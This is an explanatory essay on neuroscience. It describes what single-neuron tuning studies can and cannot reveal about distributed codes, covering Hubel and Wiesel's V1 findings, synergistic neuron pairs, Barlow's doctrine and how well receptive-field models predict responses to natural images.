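# Limits of single-neuron tuning studies for reading distributed neural codes, from Hubel and Wiesel to trained networks

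## Tuning curves, receptive fields and distributed codes

Single-unit recording is a neuroscience technique that measures the activity of one nerve cell at a time. An experimenter places a fine electrode in a living brain and records the neuron's brief electrical pulses, or spikes, while the animal sees, hears or does something. In the late 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel used it to find cells in the visual cortex that fire for bars at particular angles. It became the standard way to study what a brain area does. Researchers found what drove each cell, one after another, and described the area by listing the results. Researchers who study artificial neural networks have adopted the method, using "unit" to mean one element of a layer.

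Single-neuron tuning studies can miss information that lies in the pattern of activity across many neurons and does not show in any one of them. How much they can miss depends on what kind of code the neurons use, so the kinds of code need careful definition.

### How an experimenter measures a tuning curve

The electrode sits between cells and picks up spikes from any that are near. In *Contrast Adaptation Contributes to Contrast-Invariance of Orientation Tuning of Primate V1 Cells* (2009), a fairly typical study of the primary visual cortex (V1), the raw signal usually contained spikes from several neurons. The experimenters sorted the spikes by waveform shape and then checked their timing. A neuron cannot fire again immediately after a spike, so if two spikes in a sorted group come within about 1.5 milliseconds of each other, the group probably mixes two cells.

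Laboratories use different thresholds to decide whether a group of spikes came from one neuron. *Learning of anticipatory responses in single neurons* (2015), a study of the human temporal lobe, required that fewer than 1% of the spikes follow another within 3 milliseconds, and made the final decision partly by eye. *Composite receptive fields in the mouse auditory cortex* (2023) set the limit at 1% within 1 millisecond. A "single unit" is therefore an inference, though usually a good one.

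The experimenter next looks for the neuron's receptive field, the part of the sensory input (and the pattern within it) that changes the neuron's firing. In UCLA's *RF Tutorial* (2016), an exercise that follows the historical order, students first map the field by hand, as Hubel and Wiesel were filmed doing. They then vary one property of the stimulus, such as the angle of a bar, and plot the spike rate against it.

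A neuron does not give the same response twice. It may fire 18 spikes for a bar on one trial and 22 on the next, with nothing changed on the screen. One can write the response on a trial as

$$r = f(s) + n$$

where *s* is the stimulus, *n* is noise that differs from trial to trial, and *f(s)* is the average response. The experimenter repeats each stimulus many times, the noise averages out, and what remains is *f*, the tuning curve. Averaging also throws away anything of interest in *n*, including any tendency of two neurons to vary together, which matters a good deal for groups of cells.

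deCharms and Zador (2000), in *Neural Representation and the Cortical Code*, a review of how cortical neurons carry information, point out that a tuning curve describes the neuron from the experimenter's side. The experimenter chooses which property to vary, and a neuron may depend on others. One partial remedy is reverse correlation: show thousands of random stimuli and average the ones that came just before a spike. This leaves less to the experimenter's guess. It is still a description of one neuron. deCharms and Zador add a warning about sampling, since physiologists have traditionally looked for stimuli that push a cell to its highest rate, while the cortical cells whose records they reanalysed spent most of their time at tens of spikes per second or below.

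### One neuron and many stimuli, or one stimulus and many neurons

Take three invented neurons and three bars. The numbers are average spikes per second.

| | Vertical bar (0°) | Oblique bar (45°) | Horizontal bar (90°) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| Neuron B | 8 | 18 | 8 |
| Neuron C | 2 | 10 | 20 |

Each row of the table is a tuning curve, which shows one neuron's responses to many stimuli, and each column is a population response, which shows many neurons' responses to one stimulus. A single-unit study fills in the table row by row, often over months and in different animals. At any moment, the brain has only one noisy column from which to infer the bar. Real columns are long. deCharms and Zador estimate that any one simple component of a stimulus engages something like 100,000 neurons or more in a primary sensory area.

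The difference matters even in this small table. Macmillan's *Orientation Tuning of Simple Cells in V1, and Population Coding*, a textbook exercise, shows students that a V1 cell's rate depends on the contrast of the bar as well as its angle. Suppose that halving the contrast halves every rate. Neuron A then fires 10 spikes for both a faint vertical bar and a strong oblique one, so you can't distinguish the two bars from its rate alone. But the columns differ clearly, with (10, 4, 1) for the faint vertical bar and (10, 18, 10) for the strong oblique bar.

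Those triplets are coordinates. If each neuron has its own axis, the activity of all three at one moment is a point in a three-dimensional space, called the state space. With a thousand neurons the space has a thousand dimensions, but distances and directions work the same way. The point moves as the activity changes. In *Coding in Large-Scale Cortical Populations*, MacLean and Hatsopoulos describe work in which researchers take the point's path, more than any cell's tuning, to be the code.

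A linear decoder is the simplest way to get a variable back out of the state space: multiply each neuron's rate by a fixed weight, add up the results, and add a constant if necessary. For the table above,

$$\text{estimated angle} = 45 + 2.5 \times (C - A)$$

gives 0°, 45° and 90° exactly. Neuron B has a weight of zero here, although it has a perfectly clear tuning curve and fires most for the oblique bar. The decoder also depends on the conditions under which someone fitted it. Give it the faint vertical bar and it returns 22.5°, because (1 − 10) × 2.5 is only −22.5. Dividing the difference by the sum of A and C before weighting it would cure that, but then the decoder is no longer linear.

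### The preferred stimulus is not always the best-encoded one

Neuroscientists call the stimulus at the top of a tuning curve the neuron's preferred stimulus, but it is often not the one the neuron encodes best. The curve's slope is zero at the top, so a small change in the stimulus hardly changes the neuron's firing.

Yarrow and Seriès (2015), in *The influence of population size, noise strength and behavioral task*, use as an illustration a bell-shaped curve that rises from 1 spike per second to 41, with a width of 0.1 in arbitrary units of the stimulus. Moving the stimulus by 0.01 from the peak lowers the average by about 0.2 spikes. The same step on the flank, one width out, lowers it by about 2.4. The standard measure of how finely one can tell neighbouring stimuli apart, Fisher information, captures this. For a neuron whose spike counts follow Poisson statistics (variance equal to the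 mean), observed for a time τ, it is

$$J(s) = \tau \, \frac{f'(s)^2}{f(s)}$$

which is zero wherever the slope *f′* is zero, the peak included.

The slope of a tuning curve is most informative for fine distinctions, but Butts and Goldman (2006), in *Tuning Curves, Neuronal Variability, and Sensory Coding*, asked more broadly how much a neuron's response to a given stimulus reduces uncertainty about which of all the possible stimuli appeared. For a typical bell-shaped curve with little noise, the best-encoded stimuli lay 37° to either side of the peak, near the steepest part. With four times the noise, the best-encoded stimulus was the one at the peak. This is because, as noise grows, a middling rate could be either a weak response pushed up or a strong one pushed down, while a very high rate still has few possible causes.

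Real neurons vary in whether they best encode stimuli at the peak or on the flanks of their tuning curves. When Butts and Goldman used measured values for V1, a cell with the average firing rate encoded its peak best, and a cell firing three times as much encoded its flanks best, though only narrowly. At the measured noise level, a wind-sensitive cricket neuron best encoded stimuli 67° from its peak. Tripling the noise moved the best-encoded stimulus to the peak when they considered the neuron alone, but the noise had to increase fivefold when they considered it as one of the cricket's group of four. So the stimulus a neuron encodes best depends on which other neurons are in its group. Yarrow and Seriès found the same with larger groups. They also found that the task matters, with flanks best for telling close neighbours apart and peaks best for telling widely spaced stimuli apart in a two-way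 choice.

These results are calculated from tuning curves and noise models. Yarrow and Seriès assume that each neuron's noise is independent of the others', but in cortex it is often correlated. The calculations don't establish which part of the curve an animal uses. They do show that we can't assume, without further argument, that a neuron is most informative about its "preferred stimulus", the one that makes it fire most.

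### Local, sparse and distributed codes

Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart's *Distributed Representations* (1986) gave the definitions that most people still use. In a local code each thing has its own unit, while in a distributed code each thing corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit helps represent many things.

In a local code, each unit stands for one thing, as each key stands for one character on a computer keyboard without a shift key, an example from Foldiak and Endres (2008), *Sparse coding*. Such a code can be read from a single unit, but ten on-off units can represent at most ten things. A dense distributed code uses every combination of the ten, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns, but a single unit usually provides little information about what is being represented. A sparse code falls between the two, with only a small share of its units active at a time.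 There are 45 patterns with exactly two of ten units active, and about 2.6 × 10²³ with ten of a thousand active. A local code is the limiting case of a sparse one. Foldiak and Endres argue that sparse codes are a favourable compromise because a linear decoder can read out far more from a sparse pattern than from a dense one, which may require decoding the whole population through several layers.

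Besides increasing capacity, distributed codes can help a network generalize. Hinton and colleagues imagine a network learning that chimpanzees like onions. If overlapping patterns on the same units represent chimpanzees and gorillas, strengthening the connections from the chimpanzee pattern automatically makes the network predict something similar for gorillas. With one unit per animal, this generalization happens only if the designer adds a mechanism for it. An experimenter recording from the distributed network would find units that respond to several apes and perhaps none that responds to chimpanzees alone, even though the network represents chimpanzees. In language models, units can be shared even more heavily, so that a network represents more features than it has units, which is called superposition.

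Local and distributed codes are harder to distinguish in recordings than to define. Hinton and colleagues concede that many units also become active at once in a local network where activity spreads from each unit to related units. Measuring sparseness can also mislead. Recording one neuron across many stimuli shows how selective that neuron is, which is called lifetime sparseness, but it doesn't show population sparseness, which depends on how many neurons are active for one stimulus. If ten neurons all fire for the same one stimulus in a hundred and are otherwise silent, each looks highly selective, but that stimulus activates all ten.

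### A pair of neurons that is informative only as a pair

In an extreme case, the stimulus *s* is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and *r* is the result of a fair coin flip on each trial, also 0 or 1. Neuron 1 fires if *r* is 1. Neuron 2 fires if exactly one of *r* and *s* is 1 (*r* XOR *s*). The four combinations of *s* and *r* are equally likely.

| Stimulus *s* | Coin *r* | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
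|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | silent | silent |
| 0 | 1 | fires | fires |
| 1 | 0 | silent | fires |
| 1 | 1 | fires | silent |

Suppose a stimulus *s* is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Neuron 1 fires on a random half of trials, regardless of *s*. Neuron 2 does the same as neuron 1 when *s* is 0 and the opposite when *s* is 1, so it also fires on half the trials for either value of *s*. Both tuning curves are therefore flat, and each neuron alone carries 0 bits of information about *s*. Anyone who sees both neurons knows *s* for certain, so the pair carries 1 bit, which is the uncertainty removed by answering a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Griffith and Koch (2012), in *Quantifying synergistic mutual information*, treat this as the standard case of synergy, meaning information that a set of variables carries together but no member carries alone.

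Studying single neurons more carefully would not help here, because more trials would only show more precisely that each tuning curve is flat. Recording neuron 1 on Monday and neuron 2 on Tuesday permanently loses the information, because the coin flips no longer match. Even simultaneous recording is not enough if the decoder is linear. The best-fitting weights are both zero, and a threshold on a weighted sum gets at most three of the four kinds of trial right. The decoder has to compute whether the two neurons' responses differ, which is a nonlinear function of them.

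All this proves that such a code is possible, but it is not evidence that any brain uses one. Physiologists have measured much milder effects, and their results somewhat conflict. Schneidman, Puchalla and colleagues (2011), in *Synergy from Silence in a Combinatorial Neural Code*, report that estimates for small groups of cells in many neural systems had shown mild redundancy, the reverse of synergy, in which cells carry partly the same information. *Rank Order Coding* (2016) reports that in recordings from the retina, synergy makes up a considerable fraction of the information that pairs of cells carry.

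Some of the disagreement may come from how synergy is measured. The obvious measure subtracts the information each neuron carries alone from the information the pair carries together. This gives synergy minus redundancy, and the two can cancel, so a result of zero doesn't rule synergy out. Griffith and Koch construct a pair with one bit of each, for which the result is zero. More recent work, such as the auditory study *Neural Response Reliability as a Marker of the Transition of Neural Codes* (2025), separates the pair's information into unique, redundant and synergistic parts.

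### Four questions about a unit

Researchers often say that a neuron "codes for" something, and the phrase runs together at least four questions.

What drives the unit? This is the question that a tuning experiment answers, for the stimuli that the experimenter tried.

What someone can decode from a neuron depends on whether they read it alone or with others. A pair of neurons can fully determine a stimulus even when neither neuron alone carries any information about it. The result also depends on the decoder, and an investigator with a computer can use decoders that no neuron could implement.

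A neuron's tuning does not show how the rest of the brain uses its signal. deCharms and Zador describe two neurons in a motion area of the cortex with identical responses, one of which has no axon, the fibre that carries spikes to other cells. A tuning experiment and a decoder would give the same results for both, but only the experimenter can use the signal of the neuron without an axon. Their more realistic example is an auditory neuron with elaborate tuning in a sleeping animal. If its signal is used during sleep only to trigger a startle at loud noises, then it means only "loud noise" to the animal. To find out how the signal is used, one can check whether the neuron's random fluctuations, and not just its average response, correlate with the animal's behaviour. A better test is to silence or stimulate the neuron and observe the behaviour.

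Silencing a unit does not by itself show what computation it serves. deCharms and Zador imagine a neuron that keeps a circuit synchronized by firing at a steady ten spikes per second. The circuit fails without it, so the neuron is necessary, but its firing carries no information about the input or the output.

The stimulus doesn't affect neuron 1 of the coin-flip pair, but one can decode the stimulus perfectly from the two neurons together. The pair forms what cryptographers call a one-time pad, with neuron 1 as the key and neuron 2 as the scrambled message. An experimenter who had only their two flat tuning curves would probably have set both cells aside as unresponsive. Whether any other cell reads the pair depends on wiring that the recordings don't show.

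## Hubel and Wiesel's maps of primary visual cortex

Single-unit recording has had its clearest success in V1, also called the striate cortex, where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex. *Receptive fields of single neurones in the cat's striate cortex* (Hubel and Wiesel, 1959) described 45 V1 cells in detail, and two larger papers followed in 1962 and 1968. These papers gave rise to the textbook picture of V1, in which cells respond to lines at particular angles, sit in columns with others that prefer the same angle, and get their properties by combining the outputs of simpler cells.

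### Earlier work on the retina, the frog and touch

In 1953 Stephen Kuffler shone small spots of light on the cat's retina and recorded from ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve. Each cell had a round receptive field with two zones. In an on-centre cell, light in the middle raises the firing rate and light in the surrounding ring lowers it. An off-centre cell does the opposite. The zones oppose each other, so a spot that just fills the centre has more effect than one that covers the whole field. A map made with small spots was enough to predict how the cell would respond to larger shapes.

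Mapping with spots was much less useful in the frog. In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959), Jerome Lettvin and colleagues moved objects in front of the animal and recorded from fibres of its optic nerve. One kind of fibre responded to a small dark object moving through its receptive field but hardly at all to a long straight edge, which a map made with spots would not have revealed. The researchers wondered whether these fibres might detect bugs.

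Vernon Mountcastle's recordings from the touch area of the cat's cortex, published in 1957, suggested that cells might be arranged in columns. The cells along a track running straight down from the surface all responded to the same kind of stimulus. Some columns responded to light contact or the bending of hairs, and others to pressure on deep tissue or movement of a joint.

### The shadow of a glass slide

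The 1959 experiments used 24 lightly anaesthetised cats, given a drug that paralysed their eye muscles so that the image stayed in one place on the retina. To record from a single cell for hours, Hubel used an electrode of sharpened tungsten wire. According to The Scientist's *A Serendipitous Shadow Brought the Brain’s Visual Pathways to Light*, he had developed it at the Walter Reed Army Institute of Research with a machinist's help, because the usual glass pipettes were too unstable.

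Hubel described the discovery in his 1981 Nobel lecture. He and Wiesel were using spots, as Kuffler had, including a black dot on a glass slide, and for several hours one cell barely responded. Then, as they slid the glass into the projecting instrument, the cell began to fire rapidly. The edge of the slide, rather than the dot, had triggered the response. It cast a faint straight shadow on the retina, and the cell fired when that line moved across at the right angle.

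A cell from the 1959 paper shows why spots of light had been such ineffective stimuli. A spot 1° across in the middle of the cell's receptive field produced a weak response, and a spot 8° across, covering the entire field, produced none. A vertical slit of light, 1° by 8°, drove the cell strongly. The same slit produced no response when horizontal, although it still covered the central area where the small spot had produced a response.

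Hubel and Wiesel explained this by the shape of the field, which had a long, narrow, vertical excitatory strip with an inhibitory region on each side. The effects of light along the strip add up, so a slit that fills it has the greatest effect, while a horizontal slit covers only a little of the strip and a good deal of the inhibitory regions. The cell therefore has a preferred orientation for much the same reason that a ganglion cell has a preferred spot size.

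Hubel and Wiesel were cautious about generalizing from 45 cells. They had recorded from several hundred and studied these 45 for two to nine hours each. They warned that their electrodes might have missed small cells and cells that stay silent until the right stimulus appears. They also mentioned cells whose responses no map of excitatory and inhibitory regions could explain.

### Simple and complex cells

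*Receptive fields, binocular interaction and functional architecture in the cat's visual cortex* (Hubel and Wiesel, 1962) is mainly about those unexplained cells. Hubel and Wiesel recorded from 303 cells in 40 cats while projecting slits, edges and bars onto a screen in front of the animal. They called 233 of the cells simple and 70 complex.

A simple cell has separate excitatory and inhibitory regions, divided by straight parallel lines. The effects of light add up within a region and cancel between opposing regions. A map of these regions predicts, at least roughly, the cell's response to any shape. The response depends strongly on the position and angle of the stimulus. In many of these cells, turning a slit of light by more than 5 to 10° greatly reduced or abolished the response.

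A complex cell is as selective for orientation as a simple cell but much less selective for position. One responded equally to a vertical edge anywhere in a region about 16° long. Complex cells usually either responded little to a spot of light or fired a burst both when it came on and when it went off. Widening a slit weakened the response even when the whole slit stayed on one side of the receptive field, which would make no sense in a simple cell.

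The count of 233 simple cells is uncertain. Hubel and Wiesel studied 117 of them mainly with moving stimuli, without fully mapping the regions, and acknowledged that some might have been complex. For complex cells, they had to find the best stimulus by trial and error. One cell responded only weakly to everything they projected, then fired strongly when they stuck a piece of black tape on the bright screen. They acknowledged that such a search can make a cell's requirements look more or less complicated than they are.

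Their work on the two eyes shows most clearly how much the choice of test matters. In 1959 they could drive only 9 of 45 cells through either eye, but in 1962 they found that both eyes influenced 84% of cells. The difference came from the procedure in the later study, where they found the best stimulus for the stronger eye, showed it to the weaker eye at the matching place, and then showed it to both together. A few cells fired only when both eyes saw the stimulus, so anyone who tested one eye at a time would have called them unresponsive.

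### The proposed wiring

The fibres that reach V1 come from the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay in the thalamus whose cells have round fields like those of the retina. The elongated fields must therefore arise in the cortex. Hubel and Wiesel suggested that a simple cell receives input from a set of thalamic cells whose field centres lie in a row.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose four on-centre thalamic cells feed one cortical cell, and their receptive-field centres lie in a vertical row. Each adds 10 units of drive when light fills its centre, and the cortical cell fires only if the total exceeds 15. A vertical slit of light fills all four centres and supplies 40 units, so the cortical cell fires, but a horizontal slit fills only one centre and supplies 10, which is too little. The cortical cell's preference for vertical slits comes entirely from the alignment of its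 inputs, none of which has a preferred orientation.

Hubel and Wiesel proposed that a complex cell receives input from many simple cells with the same preferred orientation and slightly different positions. If that orientation is vertical, a vertical edge anywhere in the complex cell's larger field excites at least some of the simple cells, which is enough to excite the complex cell. The complex cell is therefore less selective than its inputs, because it responds to the same orientation across a range of positions. Hubel and Wiesel thought this might be a step towards recognising a shape wherever it appears.

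Hubel and Wiesel had recorded the response properties of cells but had not traced any connections between thalamic cells and simple cells, so all of this was inference. They said plainly that they had no direct evidence of how the cortex transforms its input, and that their wiring diagrams "should not be interpreted literally". Their evidence was circumstantial but fitted together well. The narrow strips of simple fields were about as wide as the centres of thalamic fields, and simple cells were common in layer 4 of the cortex, where most thalamic fibres end, while complex cells were rare there.

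Direct evidence for the 1962 proposal came three decades later. In 1995 R. Clay Reid and Jose-Manuel Alonso reported recording from a thalamic cell and a simple cell of the cat at the same time. If the cortical cell fires within a few milliseconds after the thalamic cell more often than their shared responses to the stimulus can explain, the thalamic cell probably connects directly to it. They found such connections mainly where the centre of the thalamic cell's receptive field overlapped a region of the same sign (on or off) in the simple cell's field, as the proposal requires. In 1996 David Ferster and colleagues cooled the cortex to silence most of its own activity and found that the thalamic input still reaching simple cells was tuned for orientation.

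The proposal does not explain why real cells keep much the same tuning width as contrast increases. In the invented example, doubling the contrast raises the input from the horizontal slit to 20 units, which is over the threshold, so the cell should become less selective. Physiologists have long argued about what keeps the tuning width stable, and have proposed inhibition within the cortex, noise in the cells' membrane voltage and adaptation, among other explanations.

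The evidence for complex cells is more mixed. Alonso and Luis Martinez found in 1998 that simple cells in layer 4 connect to complex cells in the layers above, as Hubel and Wiesel had proposed. But other laboratories found complex cells that receive thalamic input directly, so input from simple cells can't be the only way to produce a complex cell.

### Columns for orientation and for the two eyes

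To find out how the cells are arranged, Hubel and Wiesel recorded one cell after another as the electrode advanced, made small burns to mark its track, and later found the burns in slices of the brain. They also listened to the crackle from cells too far from the electrode to be told apart. When the crackle was loudest for a slit at one angle, most cells near the tip evidently responded most strongly to that angle.

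Cells recorded together always had the same preferred orientation. In four tracks perpendicular or nearly perpendicular to the surface, the orientation never changed. In slanting tracks it stayed constant for a while and then changed abruptly. Hubel and Wiesel concluded that the cortex is divided into columns running from the surface to the white matter, each about half a millimetre across at the surface and containing cells of one orientation. Each column would therefore group together the cells that the wiring they proposed would connect.

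Cells in a column differ in several ways. Some are simple and some complex, they can favour different eyes, and their receptive fields are scattered in no evident order over the same small part of the retina. Cells recorded at the same moment tended to fire together when their fields had overlapping regions of the same sign, which suggested shared inputs. Hubel and Wiesel used these recordings to compare fields, but did not ask whether the joint firing carried any information of its own.

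Hubel and Wiesel's *Receptive fields and functional architecture of monkey striate cortex* (1968) extended the work to 6 spider monkeys and 16 macaques. In one slanting electrode track in a spider monkey, the preferred orientation changed 52 times, by about 13° on average, and mostly in a steady progression. Each change corresponded to about a fiftieth of a millimetre along the surface, which made the columns look more like thin parallel sheets than pillars.

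The monkeys also had a clear second set of columns, each holding cells that favour the same eye. These ocular dominance columns were larger than the orientation columns, and their borders ran independently of the orientation columns' borders. Hubel and Wiesel had seen signs of them in cats but were not fully convinced until they raised cats with a squint, which made the division sharper.

The mix of cell types had changed considerably since 1962:

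| | Cats, 1962 | Macaques, 1968 |
|---|---|---|
| Cells recorded | 303 | 272 |
| Simple | 233 | 25 |
| Complex | 70 | 177 |
| Hypercomplex | no such class | 53 |

The fall in simple cells, from 77% in the cat to 9% in the monkey, does not show that monkeys have a smaller share of them. Hubel and Wiesel thought that most simple cells in the monkey are small and hard to isolate, and some of their electrode tracks had stopped before reaching the layers where such cells are common.

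Hubel and Wiesel had overlooked the hypercomplex cells for a different reason. These cells respond to a line of limited length and weakly or not at all to a longer one, and in the earlier work Hubel and Wiesel had not systematically varied length. They had presumably either missed these cells or called them complex because the line happened to be short enough. Once they varied length, they found hypercomplex cells in the cat's V1 too.

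Even so, Hubel and Wiesel ended the 1968 paper by saying that the function of V1 was "probably now relatively well understood" in broad outline, and that someone who knew the image on the retina could predict what most types of cell would be doing. Later researchers turned that claim into mathematical models and measured how well the models predict cells' responses.

### Why single-cell recording worked so well here

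V1 is only a few neurons away from the eye's light receptors. Hubel and Wiesel counted a complex cell as the sixth neuron in the chain that starts at the receptors, and a simple cell as presumably the fifth. They already knew how the cells in the thalamus respond, so they could compare V1's input with its output and attribute the difference to the cortex. Few other cortical areas allow such a comparison.

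A few properties are also enough to describe the useful stimuli. Suppose five properties of a line matter, such as angle, width, length, position and speed, and an experimenter wants to try ten values of each. Testing every combination takes 100,000 trials, or nearly 28 hours at one second each. Testing one property at a time takes only 50 trials, but it works only if the best value of each property hardly depends on the others. This is often true in V1. For many of the monkey cells, the best shape was the same whatever the colour. Other cells responded only when the position, shape, angle and speed were all right, and finding the right combination sometimes took hours.

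Hubel and Wiesel found that cells fired less as anaesthesia deepened, but the remaining responses had the same requirements for shape, angle and movement. Hubel's earlier recordings from awake, freely moving cats had shown the same basic organisation of the receptive fields. An experimenter could therefore use an anaesthetised, paralysed animal and test the same cell for hours. This method would not work in an area whose activity depends on what the animal is trying to do.

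The columns also helped in practice, because neighbouring cells shared an orientation. The experimenters could work out the best angle from the background crackle before they had isolated a cell, and from each cell they studied they could learn something about the thousands around it. The whole enterprise may have depended on this.

Studies of rodents suggest that cells can be tuned for orientation without an orderly map. In 2005, Kenichi Ohki, Reid and colleagues reported using a dye that brightens when a cell is active to watch many cells at once under a microscope in the visual cortex of rats and cats. Neighbouring cells in cats had similar preferences. Many rat cells were also clearly tuned for orientation, but cells with different preferences lay side by side in no apparent order. Poor eyesight can't explain the lack of a map, because grey squirrels also lack one even though they see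 well and have sharply tuned cells. Researchers have since found weak clustering in mice, but nothing like the columns of a cat.

Rodents lack orientation columns, but by the 1970s physiologists had found orientation-tuned cells in mice with single electrodes, using much the same methods as Hubel and Wiesel. So columns aren't needed to discover tuning, and they can't be essential to the wiring that makes cells selective. Without columns, though, an experimenter can't generalise from one cell to its neighbours, because the next cell may prefer any angle and the background activity the electrode picks up mixes them all. Working out what a patch of rodent V1 represents therefore takes a far larger sample of cells.

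### Barlow's neuron doctrine

In 1972 the physiologist Horace Barlow drew a general theory from such results, in a paper called *Single units and sensation*. He set it out as five propositions, which he called dogmas. In paraphrase, they are:

1. To understand the nervous system one should study how individual cells interact, since both coarser and finer levels of description miss the pattern on which behaviour depends.
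2. Sensory systems represent the stimulus as completely as they can with as few active neurons as possible.
3. Development and experience match the features that trigger sensory neurons to patterns that recur in the animal's surroundings.
4. A perception corresponds to activity in a small selection of high-level neurons, each standing for something about as complex as what a word stands for.
5. A high firing rate in such a neuron means high certainty that its feature is present.

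Barlow expected several neurons, not just one, to be active for each percept, with each contributing a part, so his code is sparse and need not be local. Researchers working on other areas later opposed his doctrine with a "population doctrine" that treats groups of neurons as the basic unit.

Orientation tuning supports the first proposition well, at least when single-neuron recording is compared with coarser methods. Before single-unit recording, physiologists had mapped V1 with evoked potentials, the summed electrical response of many cells. Hubel and Wiesel estimated that method's resolution at about one square millimetre, an area that would include several of their columns and blur the orientations together. But the proposition is about interactions between cells, which Hubel and Wiesel mostly inferred from recordings of one cell at a time.

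The evidence for economy is indirect. In 1968 Hubel and Wiesel deduced from tuning curves that any given image affects only a small proportion of V1 cells, because most lines in it are at the wrong angle for most cells. They never counted how many cells were active at once. The claim that features match the surroundings is plausible, since natural scenes are full of edges, and later theorists showed that requiring sparse activity can produce oriented receptive fields. Tuning curves alone can't establish this claim, because they don't show how the cells came to be tuned.

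Firing rate is a doubtful measure of certainty in V1. A cell's rate falls as a line turns away from the cell's preferred angle, as Barlow's proposition would suggest, but it also falls when the contrast drops, so one cell's rate isn't enough to determine the line's angle.

Orientation tuning provides almost no evidence about perception. The cats and monkeys were anaesthetized, and a tilted line at one place on the retina is very different from the sort of thing a word stands for. Hubel and Wiesel imagined a cell further along the visual pathway that would combine the outputs of complex cells and respond to one particular shape wherever it appeared, but they had not recorded one. They regarded V1 as a very elementary stage in the analysis of form.

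## Primary visual cortex tested with natural images and large recordings

In 1968 Hubel and Wiesel thought that someone who knew the image on the retina could predict how most types of V1 cell would respond. They had tested this with slits, bars and edges, the same stimuli they had used to find the receptive fields. A harder test is to map a cell with one set of stimuli, turn the map into a formula, and use it to predict the cell's response to a photograph or film that wasn't used in the mapping. By the early 2000s several laboratories were doing this, and the formulas predicted responses much less accurately than they had for bars.

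### Receptive fields as formulas

The simplest formula treats the receptive field as a set of weights, one for each point of the image. Multiply the brightness at each point by its weight and add up the results:

$$u(t) = \sum_{x,y,\tau} K(x,y,\tau)\, I(x,y,t-\tau)$$

Here *I* is the brightness of the image relative to a grey background, and *K* is the filter, positive where light excites the cell and negative where darkness does. The delay τ is there because a cell responds to what was on the screen a fraction of a second ago. A cell can't fire fewer than zero spikes, so a second step turns *u* into a firing rate:

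$$r(t) = \alpha\,[u(t)+\theta]_+^{\,p} + r_0$$

This is the linear-nonlinear model. The bracket with a plus sign sets negative values to zero. The experimenter fits the constants α, θ, *p* and *r*₀ to the cell and estimates *K* by reverse correlation.

For a simple cell, *K* usually looks like a small patch of stripes that fades out at the edges. The Gabor function describes such a patch:

$$K(x,y) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{x^2}{2\sigma_x^2}-\frac{y^2}{2\sigma_y^2}\right)\cos(2\pi f x+\varphi)$$

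The *x* axis runs across the stripes and the *y* axis along them. The exponential sets the size of the patch, *f* sets how narrow the stripes are, and the phase φ determines whether the middle of the patch falls on a stripe or on the border between two. When φ = 0, the patch has an excitatory strip with an inhibitory region on each side, like the receptive field of the cell from Hubel and Wiesel's 1959 paper.

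No single filter works for a complex cell, which may respond equally to a light bar and a dark bar in the same place. The weight there would have to be positive and negative at once. The energy model, which Edward Adelson and James Bergen published in 1985, uses two Gabor filters that differ only by a quarter of a cycle in phase, squares their outputs and adds them:

$$R = u_{\varphi}^2 + u_{\varphi+90^\circ}^2$$

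When stripes of the right width and angle drift across the field, the first filter gives cos θ and the second gives sin θ (up to sign), so their squares always add up to 1. The cell therefore responds equally wherever the stripes are, but neither filter responds if the stripes are turned to the wrong angle.

David Heeger's normalization model of 1992 adds the influence of other cells. It divides each cell's squared drive by the pooled drive of all the cells that look at the same part of the image, whatever their preferred orientation:

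$$R_i = R_{\max}\,\frac{[u_i]_+^2}{\sigma^2+\sum_j [u_j]_+^2}$$

In an invented example, *R*max is 100 spikes per second, σ is 0.2, and stripes of contrast *c* add *c*² to the pool at any angle. Stripes at the preferred angle and 20% contrast then give 50 spikes per second. Raising the contrast to 80% increases the rate to only 94, because the pool grows too. Adding horizontal stripes of 40% contrast to the original vertical ones lowers the rate from 50 to 17, although horizontal stripes alone have no effect on this cell. Physiologists had observed both effects. The model also helps with a problem that Hubel and Wiesel's wiring left open, because dividing a whole tuning curve by one number lowers it without changing its width.

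### Photographs and films

In *Do We Know What the Early Visual System Does?*, Carandini, Demb and colleagues (2005) reviewed the evidence on how well these formulas work, from the retina to the cortex. They did not entirely agree on how to interpret it.

The best results came from still pictures. David Tolhurst's group flashed 500 photographs, each for a tenth of a second, at simple cells in anaesthetised ferrets. For the best-predicted cell in the study, a Gabor filter with no second step gave predictions that correlated with the real responses at 0.73, which is about 53% of the variance. The photograph that most excited this cell contained a border at about the right place and angle. Tolhurst concluded that the receptive field captures what triggers a simple cell, even where it predicts the size of the response poorly.

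A model much like the energy model predicted the preferred orientation of complex cells in the cat to within 3.6° on average. It predicted responses to natural images better than a single filter did, but in most cells its predictions were still far less accurate than the noise in the recordings would allow.

Responses to films were harder to predict. Stephen David, Jack Gallant and colleagues showed monkeys the sequence of images that would fall on a V1 cell's receptive field if the animal were looking around a photograph. Their model included the main properties of both simple and complex cells, and it predicted about 20% of the total variance in the responses. Part of that variance is trial-to-trial noise, which no model of the stimulus could predict. David and Gallant measured the noise and excluded it, and a related model predicted about 40% of the remaining variance, called the explainable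 variance. Carandini and colleagues give this as the best estimate at the time for V1 under natural viewing. For V4, which is further along the visual pathway, they give about 10%, based on Gallant's unpublished data and a model that ignored timing.

Predictions for some other recordings were even worse. In *What is the other 85% of V1 doing?*, a talk based on a 2004 book chapter with David Field, Olshausen shows linear-nonlinear predictions for cells in anaesthetised cats that were shown films. Across the 20 cells in his figures, the correlation between predicted and recorded responses ranges from 0.03 to 0.79, with a median of about 0.28, or about 8% of the variance. These figures include noise and the model had no normalization, so they aren't comparable with the 40%. Olshausen and his colleagues also favoured the model by tuning the constants of its second step to the same films they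 used to test it.

Noise alone can't explain why the standard formulas fail, because V1 cells respond reproducibly in ways the formulas leave out. *Animation of natural scene by virtual eye-movements evokes high precision*, which recorded the membrane voltage of V1 cells in cats, found that natural scenes with simulated eye movements evoke few spikes but highly reproducible voltage changes.

A receptive field changes with the stimuli used to measure it. David and colleagues estimated each cell's filter separately from gratings and from natural images, and each filter better predicted responses to the kind of stimulus it was estimated from. The excitatory part hardly differed between the two filters, but the inhibitory part and the timing did. In V4, physiologists recorded from 90 neurons in one macaque and found that 79 had repeatable hue preferences when the screen was a single plain colour.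 When they estimated hue preferences from the same animal's responses to photographs, the two sets of preferences were uncorrelated.

### Where the 85% comes from

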